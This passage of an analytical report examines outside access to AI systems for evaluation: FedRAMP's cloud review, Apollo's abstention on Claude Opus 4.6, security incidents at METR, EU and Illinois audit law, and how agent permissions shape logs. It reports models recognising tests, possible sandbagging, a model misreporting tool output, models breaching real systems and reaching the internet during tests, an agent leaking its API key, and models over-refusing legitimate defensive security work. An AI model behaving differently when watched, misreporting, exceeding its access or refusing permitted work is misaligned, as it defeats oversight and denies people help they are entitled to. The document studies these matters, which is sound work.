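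FedRAMP authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024 anyway, with conditions for continued oversight. In a cover report, it described the deficiencies, noted that the product carried unknown risks, and urged agencies to review the material carefully. Microsoft says that FedRAMP never sent it the team's critical feedback and that the company has since met the conditions.

Under the auditing standard, a qualified opinion is not enough when what the auditor could not check might affect the financial statements as a whole. FedRAMP's cover report still resembled a qualified opinion, because it attached a list of exceptions to an approval. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, says the programme's job is to give agencies enough information to judge the risk for themselves. But the team had concluded that the missing documentation made it harder to make informed decisions about risk,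 and an agency with fewer experts was unlikely to judge that risk any better.

### How use during the review raised the cost of refusing

FedRAMP's rules allowed agencies to use GCC High while the review continued. In early 2020, a refusal would mainly have affected the Justice Department. By 2024, other agencies had adopted the product, and Microsoft had sold it to defence contractors, including Boeing. Some contractors feared they could lose government work if FedRAMP did not approve it. In its summary, the team warned that a refusal would affect agencies already using GCC High, and judged conditional authorisation the "better value".

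Under the approval rule, if the chance of a serious flaw is p, the reviewer should approve once R exceeds p(B + L) − B. With B at 1 and L at 20, that threshold is 1.1 if the chance of a flaw is 10% and 5.3 if it is 30%. A reviewer who learns nothing new in five years can therefore move from refusal to approval just because more people have come to depend on the product, which raises R. These values are invented, and FedRAMP may not have made any such calculation.

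Wider use also increases the harm a flaw could do, since a breach would expose more agencies. If L rose to 40 while R rose to 2, the threshold would be 3/41, or 7.3%, and a 10% risk would be too high. A reviewer who counts the disruption of removing a popular product should therefore also count the larger loss if it proves insecure. ProPublica's account describes the team's concern about disruption but gives no estimate of the added harm.

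However, FedRAMP had a reasonable argument for approval. The Justice Department could not easily stop using GCC High, so a refusal might have left the product in place and prevented little harm. Approving it with conditions at least gave FedRAMP some influence over what Microsoft did next.

The value of that influence depends on enforcement. FedRAMP now has roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. People who have worked there told ProPublica that it has become little more than a rubber stamp. The General Services Administration says the programme has strengthened its oversight.

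The arrangement also gave Microsoft less reason to produce the diagrams. The company could sell GCC High throughout the review, and an official government website advertised the product as "in process". A rule against new deployments until the supplier provides the requested evidence would have made refusing the product less disruptive and given Microsoft more reason to hurry. It would also have delayed agencies that wanted to replace old government data centres, which the Justice Department considered worse.

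Syracuse University could more easily wait for better logs. Nobody on its campus had come to depend on Cowork, so a delay would do little harm.

The Justice Department's own review missed that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain sensitive government systems, including GCC High, although the department barred non-US citizens from such work. Officials learned of the practice in 2025 from ProPublica's reporting. The security plan Microsoft had submitted did not mention foreign engineers. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about them before 2020, and it has since ended the practice. Data flow diagrams might not have revealed the engineers' role, since they show where data goes and not who maintains the servers.

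### An evaluator that gave no verdict

Apollo Research decided in early 2026 that it could not reach a conclusion about Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes a summary that Apollo helped write. Apollo received an early version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often wrote that it thought it was being tested.

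A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Apollo gave no formal assessment of the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) because it thought that learning much about this would require substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time. According to the summary, the tests should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Without that statement, readers would take "Apollo found no egregious misalignment" as evidence that the model was aligned.

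The obstacles were the model's behaviour and the limited time, less than two weeks between the first version and the release on 5 February. The summary does not say that Anthropic refused Apollo any access. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* has 16 entries for assessments in developers' system cards since August 2024, and this assessment is the only one that Apollo declined to complete. Apollo does not always abstain when a model is aware of tests. In May 2026, it reported the highest rate of test awareness it had ever observed, in Meta's Muse Spark, as a finding of its assessment.

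The UK AI Security Institute also tested Claude Opus 4.6, in three working days, and found no sabotage of AI safety research in its set of tasks. The model mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models, but it could often recognise a test. When the institute showed it a real conversation and a test and asked which was which, it chose correctly 80% of the time.

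The institute listed this as a limitation, along with the small number of scenarios and the possibility that the model would commit sabotage only very rarely or when sure it would escape detection. Its report resembles a qualified opinion, which was easier to give because the institute's claim was narrower. The institute could describe what the model did on particular tasks without saying how the model would behave elsewhere.

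Anthropic tried an alternative that requires white-box access, so an outside evaluator with only black-box access could not have repeated it. Its researchers found patterns in the model's activations that seemed to represent awareness of being tested, weakened them, and reran behavioural tests. Weakening one of these patterns moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with harmful requests or instructions. In three more elaborate scenarios, including one about blackmail, misbehaviour stayed near zero. But another tool for reading activations suggested that the model still often recognised the blackmail scenario as a test, so the experiment reduced the uncertainty without removing it.

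The post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that Apollo's failure to reach a result should have caused alarm and that Anthropic buried it as a procedural footnote. The second complaint is overstated, since the system card gives Apollo's summary its own section. The first is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer chose the safeguards for release based on other evidence. The model came out ten days after Apollo received the second version, and nothing in the system card suggests that the missing assessment delayed the release.

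Readers also have to remember which reviewers abstained when they weigh the evidence. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) sets out the claims in Anthropic's separate report on sabotage risk. One claim is that Anthropic found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model, and it cites external testing as part of its basis. The institute's tests can support that claim, but Apollo's cannot because Apollo abstained.

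### A paper whose reviewer could not get the code

Scientific journals also have to judge papers about AI systems that their reviewers cannot run. In May 2024, *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, such as DNA and potential drugs. One reviewer, Roland Dunbrack, repeatedly asked for the code and did not receive it. *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, an open letter by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, including Dunbrack, argues that this lack of access to the code compromised the review.

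In Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), the journal's editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, said that *Nature* sometimes accepts papers without open code after considering matters such as biosecurity. In those cases, it works with the researchers to give reviewers an alternative such as pseudocode, an outline of a program's steps that a computer cannot run.

Pseudocode lets a reviewer judge whether a method makes sense, but not whether the program produces the results in the paper. Wankowicz and colleagues point out that turning it into working software would take months, and that restricted access might still prevent a full check. A reviewer can approve the description of the method and state that the results remain unchecked, so that the editor, who makes the decision, knows what the approval covers.

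After publication, scientists could test AlphaFold 3 on a public server that allowed ten predictions a day. A scientist would need about 300 predictions, or 30 days, to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 in 100 predictions. The server did not accept new drug-like molecules, so scientists could not use it to test predictions about them, which were one of the paper's central claims.

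More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the end of May, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. By then, DeepMind had promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It published the code for non-commercial use on 11 November 2024, according to a mailing-list post that day (Goddard, 2024, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*). Only academic scientists could get the model's weights, and only on request, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

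A journal can reasonably accept more risk than a government security programme, because other scientists can correct a mistaken paper but an agency cannot recover secrets that a hacker has copied. With B at 1 and R at 0, lowering L from 20 to 4 raises the threshold from 4.8% to 20%. However, readers may take publication in *Nature* as a sign that reviewers checked the results, and in this case outsiders had to wait six months for the code.

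### Whether AI reviewers admit that they cannot tell

AI models now do some of the reading in these reviews, so it matters whether they abstain when evidence is missing. Their incentive to abstain depends partly on how people score them. Suppose a correct verdict earns one point, a wrong verdict loses c points, and an abstention earns nothing. A reviewer that is right with probability q gains on average by answering only if q is greater than c/(1 + c). It should therefore always guess if a wrong verdict loses no points, but answer only when it is more than 80% sure if a wrong verdict loses four.

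Many tests of AI reviewers give them little reason to abstain. The AI investigator in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment lost nothing by guessing, so the results are weak evidence of whether it would admit ignorance in a real audit. OpenAI's score for monitors also gives them no credit for saying that the record is incomplete.

Scoring can also hide uncertainty a reviewer has expressed. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, the human team gave two of the models a final estimate of 49%, which came close to saying it could not tell. The tally still counted one estimate as correct and the other as an error.

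Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from tests of Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous abilities, partly for signs of sandbagging. A researcher checked the grader's responses for transcripts that scored above zero for sandbagging or at least 3 out of 10 for concerning behaviour, and found no explicit cases. But a score of zero could mean either that the transcript showed an honest attempt or that it contained too little reasoning to judge. Anthropic acknowledges that this kind of check could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never mentions in writing. Letting the grader answer "not enough evidence" would show researchers which transcripts need another method, such as retraining.

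An AI reviewer may also fill a gap with what it expects to find. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported the output of its tools when the output was surprising. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491. If it did the same with an audit log, a human reviewer could miss the entry that showed something had gone wrong, so people who rely on AI summaries need to compare at least some of them with the original records.

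## When withholding access is justified and when it is excessive

A developer that denies a reviewer access may be protecting the public, its users or itself. Much of the material that helps a reviewer find a flaw could also help a thief or a competitor. Some refusals are therefore reasonable, but others prevent little harm and leave problems undiscovered.

### Reasons to refuse

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on their own computers and train away its refusals, and the developer can neither correct the copy nor switch it off. An evaluator can create some of this risk without holding the weights. Charnock and colleagues cite researchers who worked out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returned. They warn that access to activations and gradients (the signals that guide a model's training) could let someone reconstruct parts of a model,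 possibly even its weights, though they consider leaks by evaluators unlikely.

Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities often need a version of the model without safeguards, and a malicious evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack. Honest evaluators can cause harm too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three tests in which Claude models reached the internet and broke into three organisations' real systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards, and someone had misconfigured a third party's evaluation environment. The UK AI Security Institute then reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

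Users' privacy is a reason to refuse access even when the developer has nothing to lose. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and paste in their employers' documents. They agreed to share this with one company, and they can't object to an outside evaluator reading it if nobody tells them. Deleting names may not help much, because the details of a conversation can identify the person who wrote it.

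Trade secrets are also hard to recover once disclosed. A competitor that learns how a developer selects its training data can copy the method without stealing any files. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. An evaluator whose confidentiality agreement forbids sharing documents may still remember which approach failed at the last company.

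Developers and evaluators have reasons to keep test material private. If test questions leak into training data, later models may score well because they were trained on the answers. Detailed reports on dangerous abilities can also contain information about particular pathogens or ways around a model's safeguards.

### METR's security incidents

These risks depend partly on how well evaluators protect what they receive. METR (2026) described weaknesses in its own systems in an account of two security incidents that year.

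In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login. The researcher had built the application largely by instructing an AI, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, the credential that lets software use an AI developer's models, and the agent revealed it. The attacker then used the key for three weeks and spent about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free.

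METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally involve heavy use and many strange error messages. The key also had no spending limit. But it worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive data, so the attacker gained only what a paying customer could have had.

In May, METR learned from a tip-off that hackers, apparently motivated by money, were targeting it, possibly to gain access to frontier models. They used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up credentials. During the same period, METR accidentally left one of its databases open to public queries. A bug made unpublished evaluation results accessible, and the database also contained some sensitive model output that METR had included by mistake. METR counts results from private models and hidden chains of thought as sensitive.

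An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered the bug, although they had probed the same entry point in passing. METR believes nobody stole sensitive information in either incident. It does not list credentials for private models, or information about companies' architectures and training, among the exposed material.

METR's security consultant, Calif, confirmed the findings about the March theft. The conclusion about May depends more on the records METR had at the time. METR has since expanded its logging of database queries, so the earlier logs may have been less complete. Still, METR considers it highly unlikely that an attacker could have exploited the bug, found the sensitive transcripts and downloaded them without causing a single error message.

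The incidents at METR make a developer's fear of leaks more credible, since METR is an experienced evaluator that had invested in security. They also support giving evaluators separate levels of access. The March theft did little damage because METR kept credentials for private models away from staff who did not need them. The May exposure was more serious because sensitive data had ended up in a database meant for less sensitive material.

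### How to judge a refusal

To tell a justified refusal of access from an excessive one, it helps to ask whether the harm from granting access is specific, whether narrower access would avoid it, who decides, and whether the developer discloses the refusal.

A developer that withholds material should be able to name it and explain how someone could misuse it. An expert can check the claim that particular probabilities would reveal a model's architecture, but "security reasons" could apply to almost anything. A specific explanation also helps a reviewer tell whether the developer is unwilling or unable to provide the evidence. In the GCC High review, this remained unclear for years.

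Even a specific risk of harm rarely justifies withholding everything. If a company worries that customers' names will leak, it can remove the names or let the evaluator read the records on its premises. A refusal is excessive if a less restrictive precaution would give similar protection and still let the evaluator do the work.

The developer usually decides whether to withhold access, although it has the most to lose from an embarrassing finding. It may need to decide quickly during an attack, but an independent person with access to the material could review a longer-term refusal. The developer should also let the evaluator say publicly which material was withheld and why, so that readers know the review was incomplete.

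OpenAI's refusal to let METR and Redwood query the main model in the Hugging Face attack meets these criteria fairly well. The danger was specific, and METR could disclose the restriction. But OpenAI made the decision itself, and the public account does not show whether a few supervised queries in a sealed environment would have been safe.

### What supervised access could be worth

Suppose a hypothetical system has a 10% chance of a serious flaw that would cause a loss of 20 units, and deeper access would raise a review's chance of finding that flaw from 30% to 80%. If finding the flaw always prevents the loss, deeper access reduces the expected loss by 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 = 1 unit.

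This is more than the 0.50 in the earlier table, which assumed that refusing a system causes no loss. A reviewer with only the weaker review would have refused every system in that case, but here the developer releases the system after any clean report, so each missed flaw causes its full loss.

Now suppose a leak would cause a loss of 50, and its probability depends on how the evaluator gets access.

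| Access | Losses avoided | Expected loss from a leak | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper access refused | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Material sent to the evaluator, 4% chance of a leak | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Supervised access at the developer's site, 1% chance of a leak | 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

The developer would be right to refuse to send the material but should still allow some deeper access. The break-even chance of a leak is 2%, because 0.02 × 50 = 1.0.

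Supervision may also make the review worse. If it lowers the share of flaws found from 80% to 55%, supervised access avoids losses of only 0.5, the same as the expected loss from a leak. If the share falls below 55%, refusing access would be better than granting supervised access on these terms.

The answer also depends on who bears the losses. Suppose the developer would bear all the loss from a leak but only a quarter of the loss from a flaw, with users bearing the rest. Supervised access would avoid losses of 0.25 for the developer but risk losses of 0.5. The developer would refuse access, even though it and its users together would gain 0.5. Who decides therefore matters even when the developer estimates every probability honestly.

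Real estimates would be far less certain. Two incidents at METR do not give a general probability of a leak, and no sensitive data seems to have leaked in either.

### Ways to narrow access

At a supervised site, evaluators read documents or run tests on the developer's premises and equipment. Charnock and colleagues list further precautions that other industries use, including accounts that expire automatically, checks on staff, and a log of every file someone opens. These measures make copying harder and easier to trace, but they take up the developer's staff time and do not stop evaluators from remembering what they read.

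A restricted interface lets an evaluator run approved operations on a model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For example, an evaluator could send in training examples and test the retrained model without downloading it. The model's outputs can still reveal secrets, as the research on word probabilities shows. The developer also runs the interface, and may therefore be able to record the evaluator's questions and prepare for them next time.

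Secure enclaves could protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's private test questions. An enclave is a part of a computer whose hardware keeps the data inside hidden, even from the machine's owner. The developer could load the model and the evaluator could load the questions, and only the results they had agreed on would come out. The evaluator would still need proof that the enclave contained the same model the public would use. Charnock and colleagues add that current arrangements require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

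A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a particular model reached a particular score on a test while keeping its weights secret. The evaluator would not have to trust the developer's calculations, but would learn only what the statement covers. From a proof that a model refused 99% of a fixed set of dangerous requests, an evaluator cannot learn how the model handles requests outside the set or follow up on an odd answer.

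Charnock and colleagues think that enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale. For now, supervised sites and restricted interfaces are more practical.

### The argument for wider access

Charnock and colleagues argue that wider access has two main benefits. It makes evaluations more rigorous, because evaluators can use more methods and bring expertise the developer may lack. It also gives governments, customers and the public more reason to trust the results. For example, if outsiders can keep using a version of a model after a newer one appears, they can repeat the developer's tests and find out whether it published only its best results.

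Besides security, the main obstacle is staff time. Somebody at the company has to set up accounts, supervise visitors and answer questions, and the people who know how to do this may be busy with a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that common standards would reduce the time companies and evaluators spend negotiating each set of terms.

To make those terms easier to describe, they propose three access levels. Each includes the access in the level above it in the table.

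| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it may be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including versions without safeguards and the chain of thought | Instructions built into the product, its tools, and an outline of the training data | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Word probabilities and retraining on the evaluator's own data | Detailed methods of internal tests | Models with much greater abilities than their predecessors |
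| AL3 | Activations, gradients and custom training methods | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | Cases where the release depends on the result |

A developer can mix levels of access. For example, one that is worried about revealing its training methods could give evaluators deeper access to the model but share less about how it was made. Some combinations waste effort, such as giving an evaluator a large collection of internal reports but only a week to work, which is probably too little time to read them.

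Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies because existing safeguards could probably control the remaining risks. That seems plausible, since they found companies providing several parts of it. AL3 is less certain because, when they wrote in January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models.

The paper also suggests that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the difficulties, since companies already volunteer for outside assessments. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the companies largely chose the terms. Their willingness to provide limited access does not establish that deeper access would be worth the risk to them. The paper also appeared before METR's two incidents, which give some reason to examine an evaluator's security before moving to the next level of access.

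### Terms of use that deter independent testers

Many people who test AI systems have no agreement with the developer and use the public product, under terms that often forbid the methods they need. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will help with a crime may have to try to make it help, which looks the same to the company as attempted misuse.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) argued that AI companies' terms of service, and the way companies enforce them, deter good-faith research because researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. It proposed that developers commit to a legal and technical safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for responsible safety research. Some companies already had access programmes for researchers, but the paper argued that these were a poor substitute because they were underfunded,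 reached only part of the research community and depended on the companies themselves.

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* compares their position with that of software security researchers, who have voluntary protection from many companies, established ways to report flaws, and safeguards from the US Department of Justice. Research on AI safety had no comparable protection.

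According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere allowed stress tests and attacks on its interface if researchers disclosed flaws appropriately, but made no explicit legal promise. The exact scope of both policies was unclear. Other leading companies protected only traditional security research, such as work on unauthorised access to accounts.

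Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop still wanted stronger legal and technical protection. Freedom to Tinker reports that Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind also described a more practical problem. Software testers have rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when. But a flaw in an AI model can affect every company that builds on it, and even with a promise not to sue, it would still be unclear whom to tell first.

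Independent testers still have much less access than invited ones. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that organisations without a relationship with an AI company often cannot get full access to its models and training data. The opinion article gives no figures on how often this happens, but the claim is consistent with the embedded-assessor agreements of 2026, which cover only organisations the developers chose.

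Companies can fairly object to a broad safe harbour, because a criminal could claim to be a researcher. But a ban on testing mostly deters people who respect the terms. A narrower rule could protect researchers who report flaws privately, stop once they have enough evidence and avoid touching other people's data. The company could still suspend anyone who broke those conditions, but would have to give a reason.

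### Security defenders whom AI models refuse to help

Restrictions on models can also hinder people investigating an attack on their own systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), after the July 2026 break-in the company first tried to analyse the attackers' actions with leading commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests. The analysis involved large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

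Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the company used the model to analyse more than 17,000 logs. Hugging Face wrote that AI had let it do days of work in hours, while keeping the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside its own systems. According to SC Media, it now advises other defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need it.

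*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that models refused legitimate requests for help with cyber defence. The paper analysed 2,390 prompts from an authorised competition. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse requests that contained security-sensitive terms as requests that did not. They refused the most critical defensive tasks most often, and were more likely to refuse when users said they had permission.

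A model has good reason not to trust a user's claim to be a defender, since an attacker can make the same claim, but it has less reason to treat the claim as a sign of bad intent. A narrower solution is for the provider to verify a defender's identity in advance and then relax the safeguards for that account. METR mentions that some models already come with "know-your-customer" restrictions, which could make this possible, though checks that take days would not help a company in the middle of an attack.

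In Hugging Face's case, blocking the requests probably prevented little harm, because a model without the same restrictions was available for free. Cyber safeguards can still be useful in other cases, because planning a new attack is different from reading the traces of a past one, and the best commercial models may help attackers more than free ones do. A provider should weigh how much extra help its model gives attackers against how much a refusal delays defenders.

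### What EU law can compel

When a regulator can legally demand access, the developer no longer decides alone whether to withhold access. In the European Union, the European Commission and its AI Office have this power over general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office conduct an evaluation to check whether a provider is complying with the AI Act, if the information the Office has already requested is insufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the Union as a whole. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. A request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for failing to comply. Before requesting access, the Office may talk to the provider about the provider's own tests and safeguards.

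Detailed rules followed in European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The access that the Commission may demand includes:

- the model's weights and source code
- the computer systems that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it
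- any level of access that the provider's own employees have.

This goes further than most of the voluntary agreements between developers and evaluators. The provider must also ensure that no technical or other constraint seriously impedes the evaluation, and the Commission can set a minimum speed for the service. But the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so the Commission would find it hard to justify demanding a model's weights to answer a question that a few hundred prompts could settle.

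The Commission can also make the provider stop logging its evaluators' activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. This prevents the developer from learning the test questions, as it can when evaluators use restricted interfaces. But the same logs could help detect an intruder using an evaluator's stolen credentials, as the thief did with METR's key, so the Commission would need good records of its own.

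The Commission may appoint outside experts as examiners. It must first consider any contracts the experts have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and whether the experts' security is adequate. Providers can object to an expert if they give reasons, but the Commission decides. These rules address much of the concern about leaks without letting the developer choose its own examiner.

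The Commission does not have to examine every model before release, so a model could reach the public before the Commission has tested it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes requests for information as the foundation of enforcement, with evaluations available when those requests are not enough. In urgent cases where a provider appears to have broken the law, the Commission can order temporary measures, including keeping a model off the market.

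### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making it the first US state to require outside audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From 1 January 2028, a developer must hire an independent auditor every year if it trains models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and its corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

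Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risk and whether its internal controls work. The Act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of documents the developer published under the Act, but its audit provisions do not mention model weights or a right to run tests. An auditor might argue that these checks require testing a model, but a developer could reply that documents and interviews are enough.

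The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, keep information confidential, and accept limits on taking notes and on copying or keeping material. If the developer later disputes a finding, the auditor may therefore have little evidence to support it, especially without notes.

The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information examined, so readers should get some idea of what the audit covered. However, the Act does not explicitly require a list of requests that the developer refused.

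Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must also describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. These rules meet the need for disclosure better than OpenAI's monitoring pilot did, but the developer still makes the first decision about which redactions are necessary.

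State officials may have no easy way to check the redactions. They receive the redacted report, and DLA Piper notes that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to the full one. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a model and for five more years. The Act also exempts any unredacted report that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain some of these reports, but the Act does not explain how.

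## How an agent's permissions decide what reviewers can see

A legal right to read an AI agent's records is of little use if the agent's work left no records. Organisations set an agent's permissions mainly to prevent damage, but they also affect how much a reviewer can find out afterwards about what the agent did.

### From request to record

Suppose a company uses an agent to repair a failed billing job. The agent finds that one customer's record has the currency code "EURO" where the software expects "EUR", and tries to correct it. The agent's language model can't change the record directly, so it produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives details such as the customer number and the new code. Other software then decides whether to carry out the call.

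In Claude Code, this surrounding software enforces the permission rules. Instructions in a prompt can influence what the model attempts, but Anthropic says they don't change what the software allows. Anthropic lists six checks that a request can pass through, in this order: hooks (checking programs that an organisation can write itself), deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode, allow rules, and a final function that settles any request still undecided. The code editor Zed also checks for denials before checking whether to ask the user.

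In Claude Code, a deny rule overrides even a more specific allow rule. A reviewer who finds a rule allowing an action therefore has to check for deny and ask rules covering the same action before concluding that the agent could take it freely.

If the software allows the call, the tool corrects the currency code and returns a result to the model. Claude Code can log both the decision and the result. According to Anthropic, the entry for a decision contains the tool's name, whether the software accepted or rejected the call, the time, and a number for ordering the session's entries. It also includes the source of the decision, such as a setting, a hook or the user. The entry for a result can add an error message and the size of the output, but not necessarily the output itself.

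*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to learn who uses AI agents, and where, why and how. A person or a program may read the logs later, but real-time monitoring can stop a harmful action without keeping any record, which leaves an investigator no evidence to examine.

Fast monitoring can also alert a human reviewer while the agent is still working. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model in training reached the live internet in September 2026. According to OpenAI, its monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

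In July 2026, only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from OpenAI agents running GPT-5.5 or a model at least as capable was eligible for monitoring, according to an estimate from the METR and Redwood pilot that CNA reported. OpenAI has since said that it monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of its frontier models, as well as internal use of Codex.

### What each rule leaves behind

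The table shows what a reviewer could find in a system that logs decisions in the way Claude Code does.

| What happened | Evidence afterwards |
|---|---|
| An allow rule matched and the action ran | The tool, the time, the result, and a setting as the source of the decision |
| An ask rule produced a prompt and a person approved | The same details, with a person as the source |
| An ask rule produced a prompt and a person refused | The tool, the time and the refusal, but no result |
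| A deny rule blocked one kind of call | The attempt, and a setting as the source of the refusal |
| A deny rule removed a whole tool | No attempt; only the saved settings show that the agent lacked the tool |

A deny rule can cover particular calls to a tool, such as those that delete files. The tool then stays available, and Claude Code blocks a matching call when the agent attempts it. If the rule covers the whole tool, Claude Code hides the tool from the model, so the model never tries to call it.

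Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether the billing agent ever tried to delete a customer's record, and finds no attempts in a year of logs. If a rule was blocking each deletion as the agent attempted it, the lack of attempts in the logs is good evidence that the agent didn't try. If the agent never had a tool for deleting records, the logs are no evidence either way. Removing the tool may still be the safer choice, but the reviewer then needs to know which settings applied on each date. Claude Code users can keep their settings in version control, which preserves earlier versions of files.

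A permission system can refuse an agent's action even when the agent has attempted nothing improper. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code runs unattended in Manual mode, it denies calls that need approval unless somebody has arranged approval in advance. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews many actions in place of the user, and Claude Code denies an action if this review returns no verdict. A reviewer who counts refusals without checking the reasons could mistake a technical failure for misconduct.

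A person who answers a request to run a command with "Yes, and don't ask again" can create a saved rule that applies to later sessions in the same project. Hundreds of actions may therefore depend on one decision, which a reviewer has to find to know who authorised them.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several frameworks, the software kits that developers use to build agents, and found that they controlled which tools an agent received but did not, by default, authorise each call to those tools. Developers can still log an agent's calls, but unless they add an authorisation check, the log will have no record of whether each call was permitted.

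### Narrow and broad rules

An agent with permission to run any program can deal with unexpected problems, but the log may show only that a program ran. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes the tools in Pi, an open-source kit for coding agents. Pi's tool for reading files takes a file's location, so a complete log entry identifies the file. Its tool for running commands takes a line of free text, and that command could list a folder's contents or start a program that changes thousands of records.

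The difference matters most when the log omits details. Anthropic says that traces from Claude Code, which link each prompt to the actions that follow, leave out prompt text and the inputs and content of tools unless someone chooses to include them. Spencer Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, says Cowork's logs include full details automatically.

Without those details, a reviewer can learn little more from an entry for a command tool than when a program ran and whether it succeeded. If the agent uses a tool that can only correct currency codes, the reviewer can tell from the tool's name alone what kind of change the agent made.

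Recording the full command helps reviewers but may not be enough. If the command starts a script, the reviewer also needs the version of the script that ran. Detailed log entries can also contain customers' personal data, which gives the company a reason to restrict who reads them.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes five levels at which companies can limit an agent: the tools it can see, whether the current step requires the chosen tool, the details of the call, the data that comes back, and the authority the agent passes to a helper agent. A rule about call details could let the billing agent change only the currency code, and only for customers whose payment failed. A reviewer could then compare each logged call with the rule.

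### Whose name is on the action

If an agent uses an engineer's account, the billing database will probably attribute the agent's changes to the engineer. A reviewer who finds a mistaken refund can't tell from the database alone whether the engineer or the agent issued it.

Security can be a reason to run an agent's actions under a person's credentials. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sits between an agent and services such as Gmail. It keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and uses them to forward the calls the user has permitted. This prevents the agent from leaking the credentials, but a service that records only the account name would list the user as the author of every action. A reviewer would need MiniScope's own records to separate the agent's actions from the user's.

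A record can identify the agent but not the person who gave it the work. In channel sessions of Claude Tag, which can run in Slack, Claude works under an identity that belongs to the whole organisation. Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on the log's user fields to find out who made a request.

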